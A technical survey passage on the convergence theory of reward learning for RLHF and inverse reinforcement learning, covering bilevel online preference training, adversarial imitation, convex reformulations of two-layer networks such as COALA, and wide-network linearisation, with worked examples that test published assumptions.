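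A shared low-loss region helps training, but strong one-point convexity can hold across it only with a small μ. Integrating the one-point inequality along the line from θ⋆ shows that the loss at distance R exceeds the minimum by at least μR²/2. Suppose one fine-tuned reward model is the minimiser, and a second model at distance 1 has a loss only 0.001 higher. If the inequality holds along the line between them, μ is at most 0.002. With L = 1, the contraction proof then guarantees, at best, that the squared distance halves every 170,000 steps or so.

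## Training the reward and the policy together

The guarantees so far assume the human data is fixed before reward training starts. In online training, people judge responses from the current policy, so the reward influences the data used to correct it. Learning from demonstrations has a similar loop, because the likelihood of an expert's actions depends on the best policy for the reward being fitted.

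### A loss whose data depend on the reward

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, write online training as a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. The upper level chooses reward parameters θ that fit people's comparisons. The lower level requires the policy π_θ to be optimal for r_θ. The two are coupled because the upper loss averages over pairs sampled from π_θ:

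F(θ) = average Bradley–Terry loss of r_θ on pairs drawn from π_θ.

For a linear reward, the loss is convex in θ when the pairs are fixed. But changing θ also changes the pairs, so the resulting objective F may not be convex.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, whose features differ by 1, and people prefer the first 73% of the time. The correct reward weight c is then 1. If the reference policy picks each response half the time, the optimal policy with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty picks the first with probability p = σ(c/β). Two samples from it differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If they are identical, the score gap is zero and the loss is log 2. Hence

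F(c) = log 2 + 2p(1 − p)(ℓ(c) − log 2),

where ℓ(c) is the expected loss on a pair of different responses. ℓ is convex and lowest at c = 1, but for β = 1, F is lowest at c ≈ 0.80. A smaller weight makes the policy less decisive, so it produces more pairs on which the model can beat a coin toss. For β = 0.1, the minimum moves to about 0.15.

F also slopes in the wrong direction far from its minimum. When β = 1, F falls as c increases beyond about 3.4, so descent that starts there makes c grow without limit. The reward is badly wrong in this region, but increasing c makes the policy produce almost none of the pairs that would reveal the error.

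Alternating between reward and policy training avoids both problems here. If reward training treats the current pairs as fixed, its gradient is 2p(1 − p)ℓ′(c), so gradient descent always moves c towards 1. Progress can be slow, since the factor 2p(1 − p) is only 0.013 at c = 5. *On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* criticises alternating methods for ignoring how the policy affects the data. This criticism is stronger when no reward in the class matches people's preferences exactly, because the best fit then depends on which pairs the policy produces. In the two-response example, though, alternation has the right target, unlike the bilevel loss.

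### Maximum likelihood from demonstrations

For demonstrations, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, maximise the discounted log-likelihood of an expert's actions under π_θ. Here π_θ maximises discounted reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping its choices random. Let V_θ be the highest total of reward and entropy that any policy can achieve. The log-probability of an action is its value minus the value of the state, and most of these terms cancel along a trajectory. In expectation, that leaves

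log-likelihood = expert's discounted reward under r_θ − average of V_θ over starting states.

If the reward is linear in θ, so is the first term. Each policy's total is also linear in θ plus a constant, so V_θ, the maximum of these totals, is convex. The likelihood is therefore concave, and every stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion by proving that their problem is the dual of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

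A nonlinear reward brings back the extra curvature term that appeared in the comparison loss. In a one-step problem, the Hessian of the log-likelihood is

−Cov_π(∇r) + (expert's average of ∇²r − policy's average of ∇²r).

The covariance of the reward gradients under π_θ can only make the likelihood curve downwards, as concavity requires. The difference in brackets can have either sign and is zero when the policy matches the expert.

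Computing π_θ exactly before every reward update would take a lot of computation, so the algorithm alternates between small updates to the policy and the reward. It evaluates the current policy under the current reward, then gives each action a new probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. It then samples one trajectory from the expert and one from the new policy, and moves θ in the direction of the discounted sum of reward gradients on the expert's trajectory minus the same sum on the policy's. The policy converges geometrically when the reward is fixed, so it can stay close to π_θ if the reward steps are small.

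After K iterations, the average squared gradient of the likelihood is of order 1/√K, and so is the average gap between the log-probabilities of the current policy and those of π_θ. Halving the typical gradient norm therefore takes about 16 times as many iterations. For a nonlinear reward, the theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary point, which could be a saddle or a poor local maximum. The proof assumes that the influence of the starting state decays at a geometric rate. It also assumes that the reward's gradient is bounded and Lipschitz in θ, which excludes ReLU rewards.

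The method still worked well in simulated robot tasks with just one expert trajectory. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 4,984, compared with 4,572 for f-IRL, the best earlier method tested on that task, and 5,926 for the expert. The learned reward carried over only partly to a changed body. When Zeng and colleagues disabled part of the robot and trained a policy on the learned reward, the policy scored 188, compared with 156 for one trained on f-IRL's reward and 320 for one trained on the true reward.

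### What a linear reward adds

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen et al., 2024) proves a global convergence guarantee for linear rewards whose weights' absolute values sum to at most 1. The policy maximises reward plus entropy, while the reward player chooses weights that minimise how far the expert falls short of the best policy. Without the entropy term, a constant reward would solve this problem trivially, because every policy would be optimal.

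Their algorithm also alternates small steps, but it estimates the quantities that Zeng and colleagues assume are known exactly. It samples trajectories of random length, with the stopping probability chosen so that the estimates of discounted sums are unbiased. For a fixed policy, the objective is linear in the weights, so standard results for online convex optimisation bound the reward player's total regret. A second bound shows that the policy stays close to the optimum for the changing reward. Together, the two bounds imply that about 1/ε² samples suffice to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, plus an error term if no reward in the class explains the expert.

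The algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ samples to bring the policy within ε of the expert's in total variation, a measure of distance between probability distributions. The exponent doubles from 2 to 4 because a shortfall in the entropy-regularised objective bounds only the square of this distance. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the algorithm needs 10,000 samples to reduce the shortfall to ε and 100 million to reduce the distance to ε.

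This analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, access to a simulator that can start in any state, and policies that visit every relevant state often enough. It guarantees a reward that explains the expert's behavior, but this may not be the expert's actual reward.

### Adversarial imitation and the size of the regulariser

In generative adversarial imitation learning, the reward tries to distinguish the expert from the learner, and the learner tries to remove the difference. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, minimise over policies, and maximise over reward parameters, the objective

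expert's value under r_θ − learner's value under r_θ − regulariser(θ).

Guan and colleagues' central assumption is that this objective is strongly concave in θ for every policy. The best reward is then unique and changes smoothly with the policy. Maximising over θ leaves a function of the policy that is non-convex but satisfies a form of gradient domination. They use this to prove convergence to the global optimum. Projected policy gradient needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, and a trust-region method in a regularised environment needs about 1/ε².

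Guan and colleagues say that linear rewards satisfy the assumption, but with a linear reward alone, the objective has no curvature in θ. Adding a regulariser (ρ/2)‖θ‖² gives it curvature ρ and does little harm. If the learner can match the expert and comes within a small ε of the optimum, the learner's and expert's values differ by at most B√(2ρε) under any reward in a ball of radius B, so the difference still goes to zero with ε.

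For a nonlinear reward, ρ must also be large enough to offset the reward's curvature. Let M be the Lipschitz constant of the reward's gradient in θ, and let H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The Hessians of the two values can differ by up to 2MH, so any ρ above 2MH is enough. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, H is 100, so any ρ above 200 is enough.

That much regularisation can defeat the purpose of using a nonlinear reward. Guan and colleagues' general guarantee bounds the remaining difference in value by the largest possible regulariser plus ε. In a ball of radius B centred at zero, the regulariser reaches at least MHB², which is also the most that the reward's deviation from its linear approximation at θ = 0 could contribute to the difference. A learner could therefore satisfy the guarantee while ignoring everything the nonlinear part of the reward could detect.

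However strong it is, a quadratic regulariser may not make the objective concave in the parameters of a ReLU reward. The objective's slope can jump upward where a unit switches on, and subtracting a quadratic doesn't remove the jump. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Network Parameterization* proves global convergence for neural networks without assuming concavity in the reward parameters, but its proof relies on very wide networks.

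### What the policy problem lacks

Online preference learning has a further difficulty in its lower-level problem, which is to optimize the policy for the current reward. Some bilevel methods differentiate the optimal policy with respect to the reward parameters, which requires inverting the Hessian of the policy's objective. These methods usually assume that the objective is strongly concave, but Shen and colleagues point out that discounted return is not concave in the policy. Other methods need only a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, but it must hold with the same constant for all rewards and policies.

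A policy with two responses shows why a uniform constant can fail. Let x > 0 be the reward gap and p = σ(y) the probability of the better response, where training adjusts y. The expected reward falls short of its upper limit by x(1 − p), and its gradient is xp(1 − p). The Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant can therefore be at most

½xp²(1 − p).

For x = 1, the constant is 0.06 at p = 0.5 but 0.00005 at p = 0.01. It is also proportional to the reward gap x, which changes as the reward is learned. With a KL penalty of weight β, the condition holds at each p with a constant of at least 4βp²(1 − p)². This bound does not depend on x, but it still goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

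Shen and colleagues avoid differentiating the optimal policy by turning the lower-level problem into a penalty. They minimise

reward loss + λ · (shortfall of the policy under the current reward)

over the reward and the policy at the same time. If the permitted shortfall is δ, a λ of order 1/δ is large enough. They call this the value penalty.

They also propose a Bellman penalty, which treats the best achievable future value of each action as known. The choice in each state then becomes a one-step problem, and adding a strongly convex regulariser of weight τ makes the penalty strongly convex in the action probabilities. The required λ falls to order 1/√(τδ). With τ = 1 and δ = 0.0001, λ is about 100 instead of 10,000, though the two penalties measure the shortfall differently.

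This strong convexity is in the probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to the weights of a network that produces them. Even with a table of probabilities, the main theorem guarantees only a nearly stationary point of the combined problem, after on the order of λ/ε iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't assume that the reward loss is convex, but it also doesn't guarantee finding the best reward.

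### Weak gradient domination for neural rewards

*On The Global Convergence Of Online RLHF With Neural Parametrization* claims a global convergence guarantee for neural rewards and policies. Its algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples to bring the squared distance from the best upper-level value down to ε. Ignoring constants, the bound is about ten million samples for a distance of 0.1 (ε = 0.01) and 10¹⁴ for a distance of 0.01 (ε = 0.0001).

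The result depends on a long list of assumptions. The last column judges each against ordinary networks.

| Assumption | Proved for a network? |
|---|---|
| The upper-level objective has a Lipschitz gradient and satisfies gradient domination in the reward parameters | No; domination fails at all-zero weights |
| The same holds for the policy's return plus a small multiple of the reward objective | No |
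| The best reward parameters are in the allowed set, and gradient noise has bounded variance | No |
| The policy's log-probabilities have bounded, Lipschitz gradients whose average outer product has eigenvalues above a positive constant | No; continuous weight symmetries make an eigenvalue zero |
| The reward has a bounded, Lipschitz gradient | Follows for smooth networks with bounded inputs and weights, but not for ReLU |
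| The distance to the best policy parameters is at most a constant times the shortfall in return | No; conflicts with smoothness |
| The policy's gradients can represent the advantages of its actions up to a fixed error | The paper cites a proof for overparameterised networks |
| The critic network can represent its own updated targets up to a fixed error | No |

The result depends mostly on the first assumption, which the paper calls "weak gradient domination." Despite the name, it has no additive error for the reward objective, so every stationary point must be globally optimal. A reward network with one hidden layer of tanh units generally violates this when all its weights are zero, as the two-weight model does at (0, 0). The assumption can hold only if the parameter set excludes such points.

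The assumption that bounds the distance to the best policy parameters is also too strong. It requires the return to fall short of its maximum by an amount at least proportional to that distance. Near a maximum inside the parameter set, a smooth return falls short by at most a constant times the squared distance, so the requirement can't hold at small distances. Requiring the shortfall to be at least proportional to the squared distance would avoid the conflict.

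The upper-level objective is also a problem because it uses the average probability that the model gives to people's choices, not the average log-probability. If people prefer one response to another 73% of the time, this average keeps rising as the score gap grows, so the model that maximises it makes the gap as large as the reward class allows. Even a global optimum can therefore recover which response people prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

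The error bound also contains the term m^(−1/6)D⁷, where m and D are the critic's width and depth. For D = 2, ignoring constants, the width must be about 4 × 10²⁴ to reduce this term to 0.01. The number of samples given in the main result does not account for this error.

### A faster rate for a weaker conclusion

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, drop gradient domination for the upper level and prove a bound of order ε⁻³. Here ε is the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective, and a small gradient doesn't guarantee a good reward, so the rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier ε^(−7/2). If the upper-level objective also satisfied gradient domination, its squared distance from the best value would be of order ε too, and the new bound would improve on the earlier one.

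The proof assumes that the return, combined with a small multiple of the reward loss, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the policy parameters. The paper states the inequality in reverse, as an upper bound on the gradient, but the proof uses the usual condition. The condition must hold for every reward with the same constant, which raises the difficulty that Shen and colleagues describe. Gaur and colleagues do not prove that it holds for any network.

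The paper also assumes that the combined objective and the return have Lipschitz gradients and Hessians, that reward and log-policy gradients are bounded and Lipschitz, and that a critic network approximates action values to within a fixed error. Gradient estimates for the upper level must be unbiased with bounded variance, and every action must have at least some fixed positive probability. A policy with bounded scores and finitely many actions satisfies the last condition. The smoothness conditions are plausible for networks with smooth activations and bounded weights, but the paper doesn't derive constants for them.

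The algorithm needs no second derivatives. It trains one policy on the current reward and another on a combination of return and reward loss, then uses the difference between their reward gradients to estimate how the reward affects the optimal policy.

### Adding curvature with a reverse-KL penalty

*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an online method called SAIL. Like DPO, SAIL expresses the reward through the policy, so it needs no separate reward model. This turns the bilevel problem into a single objective J, the average log-probability of people's choices between two responses from the current policy. J need not be concave, even for a very simple policy, because training changes which responses appear.

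The theory covers log-linear policies with fixed features. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the parameters stay in a ball of radius B around their starting point. The policy's Fisher information matrix, here the average covariance of the features, must have eigenvalues of at least μ_F > 0.

According to the first theorem, J is strongly concave if βB is below about 0.174. Even if this were true, it would cover only weak preferences. Score gaps in such a ball are at most 0.35, so predicted preferences lie between 41% and 59%.

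But a small example contradicts the theorem as stated. Suppose one prompt has two responses with features 1 and 0, the starting policy picks the first 10% of the time, and people prefer the first 73% of the time. At the starting point, the second derivative of J is about

0.067β − 0.045β².

This is positive for β below about 1.5, so J curves upwards there however small the ball is. Making the preferred response more common also makes pairs of different responses more common, so the gains reinforce each other.

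To supply the missing curvature, Wu and colleagues subtract ρ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference, with the average taken over the reference policy's responses. They call this a reverse-KL penalty, although the usual penalty averages over the trained policy's responses. For a log-linear policy, the penalty's Hessian is exactly the Fisher information matrix, so the penalty adds curvature in every direction that the features cover.

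The published formula for the required ρ contains an undefined ε and becomes negative for a large ball, where the penalty should matter most. Bounding the Hessian directly gives a usable condition:

ρ > 4β(1 + B).

In the sum 4β(1 + B), the term 4βB accounts for differences in loss between pairs, which are at most 2βB, and the term 4β accounts for the way the policy changes the loss and the mix of pairs together. Both terms multiply the same feature covariance as ρ does in the penalty, so the strong-concavity constant is at least (ρ − 4β(1 + B))μ_F. For β = 0.1 and B = 10, ρ > 4.4 guarantees strong concavity. A smaller ρ may also work, and a penalty this strong pulls the solution noticeably towards the reference policy.

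The convergence theorem needs a similar repair. At the best step size, its error factor is L/μ − μ/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient and μ is the strong-concavity constant. This factor is below 1 only when L/μ is less than 1.62, which requires the curvature to be almost equal in all directions. The ordinary contraction proof gives a factor of 1 − μ²/L², with L/μ only as a constant in front, so it proves convergence for any value of L/μ when the maximiser lies inside the ball.

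In the experiments closest to the theory, Wu and colleagues froze every layer except the last and compared the model's answers with preferred answers from a public dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the penalty raised the win rate from 5% to 13% and lowered the loss rate from 69% to 59%. For Phi-3, it raised both the win rate, from 16% to 23%, and the loss rate, from 40% to 43%. The tests used ρ between 0.001 and 0.1, but at β = 0.1 the sufficient condition requires ρ to be at least 0.4, even for a tiny ball. The gains therefore don't show that the objective was strongly concave.

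### An accurate reward can still give a flat objective

Even when the reward model is fixed and ranks every response correctly, the policy may hardly learn from it. The gradient of the expected reward is the average of (r − r̄)∇log π, where r̄ is the mean reward under the policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖gradient‖ ≤ √(variance of r) · √(average of ‖∇log π‖²).

If the policy's responses all receive nearly the same score, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy. The KL penalty doesn't help at the start of training, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference. Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance causes this flatness no matter how accurate the reward model is.

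Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose there are ten prompts, each with a good and a bad response that the policy initially picks equally often. One reward model ranks all ten pairs correctly, with score gaps of 0.01. Another ranks one pair incorrectly but has gaps of 1. Training adjusts a separate policy logit for each response, with very small steps and no KL penalty. When the policy trained on the less accurate model picks good responses 74% of the time, the policy trained on the more accurate one picks them only 50.4% of the time. The latter needs about 70 times as long to reach 74%, although it would eventually overtake the other policy, which can't exceed 90%.

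Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 100 would remove its disadvantage in this example. But with a KL penalty, this has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 100, so the policy can drift much further from the reference.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to all others. With two possible answers and the same kind of training, a policy that starts with 0.1% correct answers takes about 76 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts with 10%. The scores are equally accurate for both policies, but the weaker one rarely produces a correct answer, so its rewards vary less.

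## Frozen features, convex reformulations and wide networks

Theorists have recovered guarantees for neural rewards by freezing most layers, by rewriting training as a convex problem, by making the network so wide that it is almost linear, and by analysing feature learning directly for a very simple reward. Each of these settings lacks something that ordinary reward models have.

### Frozen features

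If developers freeze every layer except the last, the linear theory applies, provided the true reward is linear in the frozen features. If it isn't, the estimate approaches the linear reward that best predicts people's choices on the pairs they judged as the number of comparisons grows. That reward can be far from the linear reward closest to the true one.

Suppose an answer's only feature is the number of worked examples it contains, and people value one example at +1 and ten examples at −5, relative to none. If they only compare answers with none and one, the estimated weight converges to 1. An answer with ten examples then scores 10, so a policy that picks the highest score chooses an answer worth 6 less than the best one. If all three possible pairs are equally common, the weight converges to about −0.40, and the policy picks the answer with no examples, which is worth 1 less than the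 best. In both cases the training loss is strongly convex on any bounded set of weights, and descent finds its only minimum.

The best straight-line fit to these three values is off by at most 0.75. By the basic chain, a policy trained on that line would lose at most 1.5, so most of the loss of 6 comes from the choice of comparisons rather than the limits of linear rewards.

Fine-tuning the features can improve the fit, but it brings back the Hessian's second term, and Zhu and colleagues left that case open. The effect of a small amount of fine-tuning on the scores is easy to bound. If it moves each response's feature vector by at most δ, and the last layer's weights have length at most B, then no score changes by more than Bδ for given last-layer weights. With B = 5 and δ = 0.1, the gap between two scores can change by up to 1, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 73%. A proof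 could treat this change as misspecification, but then fine-tuning could only make the bound worse, even though it is meant to improve the reward.

### A convex program for a two-layer network

Pilanci and Ergen train all the weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and still get a convex problem. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU unit has only finitely many possible on/off patterns on a fixed set of training inputs.

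Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. A unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight a contributes a · ReLU(Xu) to the outputs. If D is the diagonal matrix with 1 for each input that activates the unit and 0 for the rest, this contribution equals aDXu, which depends on the weights only through the product au. The program therefore replaces the two sets of weights with a single vector v = |a|u, just as replacing ab with c made the two-weight model convex. Requiring v to produce the pattern D adds only linear inequalities, (2D − I)Xv ≥ 0.

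Weight decay of strength ν costs (ν/2)(‖u‖² + a²) per unit. For a given v, the cheapest way to split it between u and a costs ν‖v‖, which is also convex. With one vector vᵢ for each pattern Dᵢ and positive outgoing weights, and another vector wᵢ for negative ones, the problem becomes

minimise ½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + ν Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

subject to the linear inequalities. Here y is the vector of target outputs. Pilanci and Ergen prove that this program has the same minimum as ordinary training with weight decay if the network has enough hidden units, and n + 1 are always enough. An optimal network can be read off from the program's solution.

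They write out the squared-error case and extend the result to other convex losses. The result also applies to pairwise comparisons. If X contains both responses of every pair, the difference between their scores is linear in the vᵢ and wᵢ, so the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in them.

The price is the number of patterns. If X has rank r, there can be as many as

2 Σ C(n − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to r − 1,

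where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1.

| Inputs n | Rank r | Patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ |

A language model's features would typically give the last row, since 1,000 vectors with 4,096 entries each are usually linearly independent. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time of a standard solver by a constant times d³r³(n/r)^(3r), where d is the number of input features. This bound is polynomial in n for a fixed rank r, but at rank 10, doubling n multiplies it by about a billion. They note that the exponential dependence on dimension is unavoidable unless P = NP, even for networks with two hidden units.

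In practice, one can draw random vectors u, record the patterns they produce, and solve the program with only those patterns. The smaller program is still convex, but its minimum may be higher than the full program's. Pilanci and Ergen report that this sampling works very well in their experiments, often better than ordinary gradient training, and that duality bounds how far any solution is from the best.

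### COALA

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, put such a network on top of a frozen language model. Their method, COALA, has two stages. The first trains a two-layer head to classify responses as preferred or rejected, by solving the convex program with squared error and sampled patterns. The second freezes the head's first layer as well and trains only its last layer θ₂, using the loss

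log(1 + exp(−s·y·θ₂ᵀh + c)).

Here h is the fixed output of the head's hidden layer, y is +1 or −1, s is a scale factor, and c is a margin by which the preferred response should win. This second stage is ordinary logistic regression on frozen features, and its loss is convex because the exponent is linear in θ₂.

The derivation of this loss depends on how the head represents a comparison. COALA defines the reward as a multiple of log σ(yg), where g is the head's output. If the two responses count as opposite labels of the same input, the difference in rewards is proportional to log σ(g) − log σ(−g), which equals g. If the head computed a separate g for each response's text, the logarithms would not cancel and the loss would not generally be convex. For example, with s = 1, no margin, a single weight w, and a feature that is 0 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one, the loss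 would be log(1 + 2σ(w)). This rises from 0 towards log 3 as w increases, so it is not convex, because a convex function that is bounded on the whole real line must be constant.

Feng and Pilanci give convergence rates for both stages. The first stage's error falls like 1/K after K iterations of the solver. The second stage's excess loss falls like 1/k² after k steps of accelerated gradient descent, although the published algorithm uses AdamW instead. The 1/k² rate also requires a finite minimiser, which does not exist when the data are separable.

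Feng and Pilanci compared COALA with DPO, with ORPO (another method that trains directly on preferences) and with supervised fine-tuning alone. The table gives win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. EduFeedback is a synthetic set of tutoring conversations they created, and UltraFeedback is a widely used preference dataset.

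| Model | Training data | COALA | DPO | ORPO | Supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | EduFeedback | 24.6% | 24.2% | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 20.8% | 17.7% | 16.0% | 6.2% |
| Dolphin-7B | EduFeedback | 40.8% | 34.7% | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| Dolphin-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.6% | 26.4% | 22.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | EduFeedback | 40.9% | 40.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
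| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 20.6% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 7.4% |

Without the length adjustment, DPO was slightly ahead of COALA for Llama on EduFeedback, at 38.5% to 38.2%. In a double-blind survey of 107 people, COALA won 39% of the time to DPO's 29% on EduFeedback, and 43% to 25% on film reviews. Training Llama with COALA took 17.6% as much computation as with DPO.

Training so few weights saves a lot of computation. Convexity's contribution to the win rates is less clear, because DPO and ORPO also update the language model and use different objectives. A non-convex head on the same frozen features would be a more direct control.

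The guarantees also cover only the head. Feng and Pilanci stress that COALA's probabilities describe which of two responses wins, not how likely the language model is to write a given text. They expect the method to perform worse than full fine-tuning when the frozen features miss the qualities people are judging, such as fine differences in creative writing, or when the task requires the model to write in a fundamentally different way.

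### Why width makes a network nearly linear

A very wide network can train its hidden layers and still behave almost like a linear model. Around its starting weights θ₀, the score is approximately

r_θ(x) ≈ r_θ₀(x) + ⟨∇r_θ₀(x), θ − θ₀⟩.

The first-order approximation of the score around θ₀ is linear in θ, with the gradient at θ₀ as its feature vector. If the Hessian of the score has norm at most H within distance R of θ₀, the approximation error there is at most HR²/2.

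In a network with m hidden tanh units, fixed random outgoing weights of ±1/√m and inputs of length 1, the gradient's length doesn't shrink as m grows, because m small contributions add up. But each unit's curvature involves only its own incoming weights, so the Hessian's norm is at most 0.77/√m. With 10,000 units and R = 1, the linear approximation is off by at most 0.004. The earlier tanh example, where the curvature could not be made small, used a ball centred at zero and trained the outgoing weights too.

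Width doesn't make the loss exactly convex. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that the minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, whereas the solutions of a network with more parameters than data points usually form a curved surface. In the two-weight model, (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are both solutions, but the product of the weights at their midpoint is 1.125 instead of 1. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of deep learning, concludes that convexity can't be the basis for analysing such systems, even locally.

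Liu and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition instead. In place of the data covariance Σ_D, which can't be inverted when parameters outnumber comparisons, their proof uses a matrix with a row and column for every data point. Its entry for points i and j is the inner product of their gradients, and it is called the tangent kernel, K. This matrix can be invertible when there are more parameters than data points. For squared error, L = ½‖F − y‖², where F is the vector of the network's outputs,

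½‖∇L‖² = ½(F − y)ᵀK(F − y) ≥ λ_min(K) · L.

The smallest eigenvalue of K is therefore a Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant. It only needs to be positive at the starting point, because a small Hessian keeps K from changing much during training. If the eigenvalue starts at λ₀, Liu and colleagues prove that it stays above μ within distance R as long as

H ≤ (λ₀ − μ)/(2M√n · R),

where M is the Lipschitz constant of F. R must also be large enough for descent to reach a solution before it leaves the ball.

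Suppose the tanh network starts with an error of 1 on each of 1,000 training examples, and the gradients are orthogonal with length 1, which is the best case. With μ = 1/3, the condition then requires roughly 25 million hidden units. The required width grows with the square of the number of examples.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz argument is weaker for comparisons than for squared error. Its constant becomes λ_min(K) times the loss's own constant as a function of the score gaps. For a pair with a single label, the loss's constant can be no larger than half the squared slope divided by the loss, which falls from 0.18 at a gap of 0 to 0.00002 at a gap of 10. If the network is wide enough to fit every label, training keeps increasing the gaps, so no fixed positive constant holds throughout. Splitting rankings into pairs also makes the kernel of the gaps singular at any width, so a proof for rankings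 would have to use the scores of individual responses instead.

### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning with wide networks

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) use near-linearity to prove that adversarial imitation reaches a global optimum. The policy, reward and critic are all two-layer ReLU networks with fixed random output weights. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the reward and a natural policy gradient step, which adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's choices.

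The proof uses one-point convexity, under that name, for the policy's return. The return isn't convex in the policy. But the expert's return exceeds the learner's by exactly a constant times the average, over the states the expert visits, of

⟨Q(s, ·), π_expert(·|s) − π(·|s)⟩,

where Q(s, ·) lists the learner's long-term value for each action. This gives a useful inequality relative to one fixed policy, the expert's. For the reward parameters, the proof uses the fact that the objective is concave up to an error of order B^(3/2)m^(−1/4), where B is the radius of the ball around the starting weights.

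After T rounds, the expert's advantage over the learned policy is of order 1/√T for every reward in the class, plus a bias from the regulariser. This result requires a network width of order B¹⁰T⁶. With B = 1 and ignoring constants, reducing the 1/√T term to 0.1 takes 100 rounds and 10¹² hidden units, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds and 10²⁴ units. The theorem also assumes that the learner's policy covers the expert's behaviour at every round and that the environment's transitions belong to a particular linear class. It guarantees the policy's performance but not that the algorithm recovers the expert's reward.

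*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* aims to recover the reward as well. Its simpler algorithm runs k + 2 steps of policy evaluation before the k-th reward update, and the average squared gradient falls like K^(−1/4) after K reward updates. A second version avoids this inner loop by taking one policy step per reward update, but the rate slows to K^(−1/8), and the bound doesn't reduce the total number of policy steps. Ignoring constants, reaching an average squared gradient of 0.1 takes 10,000 reward updates and about 50 million policy steps in total with the first version, and 100 million of each with the second.

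Both rates have an additional error of order m^(−1/4) for a fixed ball, so the width m must be 10⁸ to reduce that error to 0.01. The paper gets from a small gradient to a global optimum by arguing that, for a fixed policy, the objective is concave in the reward parameters up to an error of order 1/√m.

As stated, this concavity result covers all parameter vectors, but it can't hold for all of them. Suppose every hidden unit starts switched off for both the expert's and the learner's actions, so the gradient is zero. Turning the units with positive outgoing weights towards the expert's actions can then raise the expert's reward from 0 to about ½, whatever the network's width m. Approximate concavity would limit the increase to order 1/√m.

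The result presumably holds only if the reward parameters stay in a fixed ball around their starting point, as the critic's do. This network divides its output by m instead of √m, so moving the parameters a distance B changes any score by at most B/√m. For B = 10 and m = 10,000 units, this bound is 0.1. Concavity up to an error of order 1/√m then follows almost automatically, because the reward can't change by more than that order.

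The paper's formula for the number of demonstrations also suggests this problem, because it has m² in the denominator. With 10,000 units, a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.07 of a trajectory.

The algorithm still does well in simulation. With one expert trajectory, it scored 5,075 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,650 for f-IRL and 5,098 for the expert. The reward network in these tests had two hidden layers of 64 units each. At that width, m^(−1/4) is 0.35, so the results support the algorithm but not the wide-network theory. The paper lists the need for very wide networks as a limitation.

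A common objection to this approach is that such networks barely learn features. Pilanci and Ergen cite earlier work showing that in this regime almost no hidden units move far enough from their starting values to learn anything useful, and that the linear approximation doesn't fully explain how well real networks perform. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the typical unit's weights move by at most about B/√m, which is a millionth of their starting length when B = 1 and there are m = 10¹² units. The network is then close to a linear model with random frozen features, so the misspecification problem returns. These features are also worse than those of a pretrained language model, which reflect a large amount of text.

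### Learning one hidden direction

Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse a network whose hidden units do move. The inputs x are vectors of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the true reward depends on a single hidden direction θ⋆ of length 1:

r⋆(x) = g(⟨θ⋆, x⟩).

The function g is a polynomial with a finite maximum. The learner observes a number y, equal to r⋆(x) plus bounded noise. Training first turns the hidden units towards θ⋆, then freezes them and fits the output weights by ridge regression, which is a convex problem.

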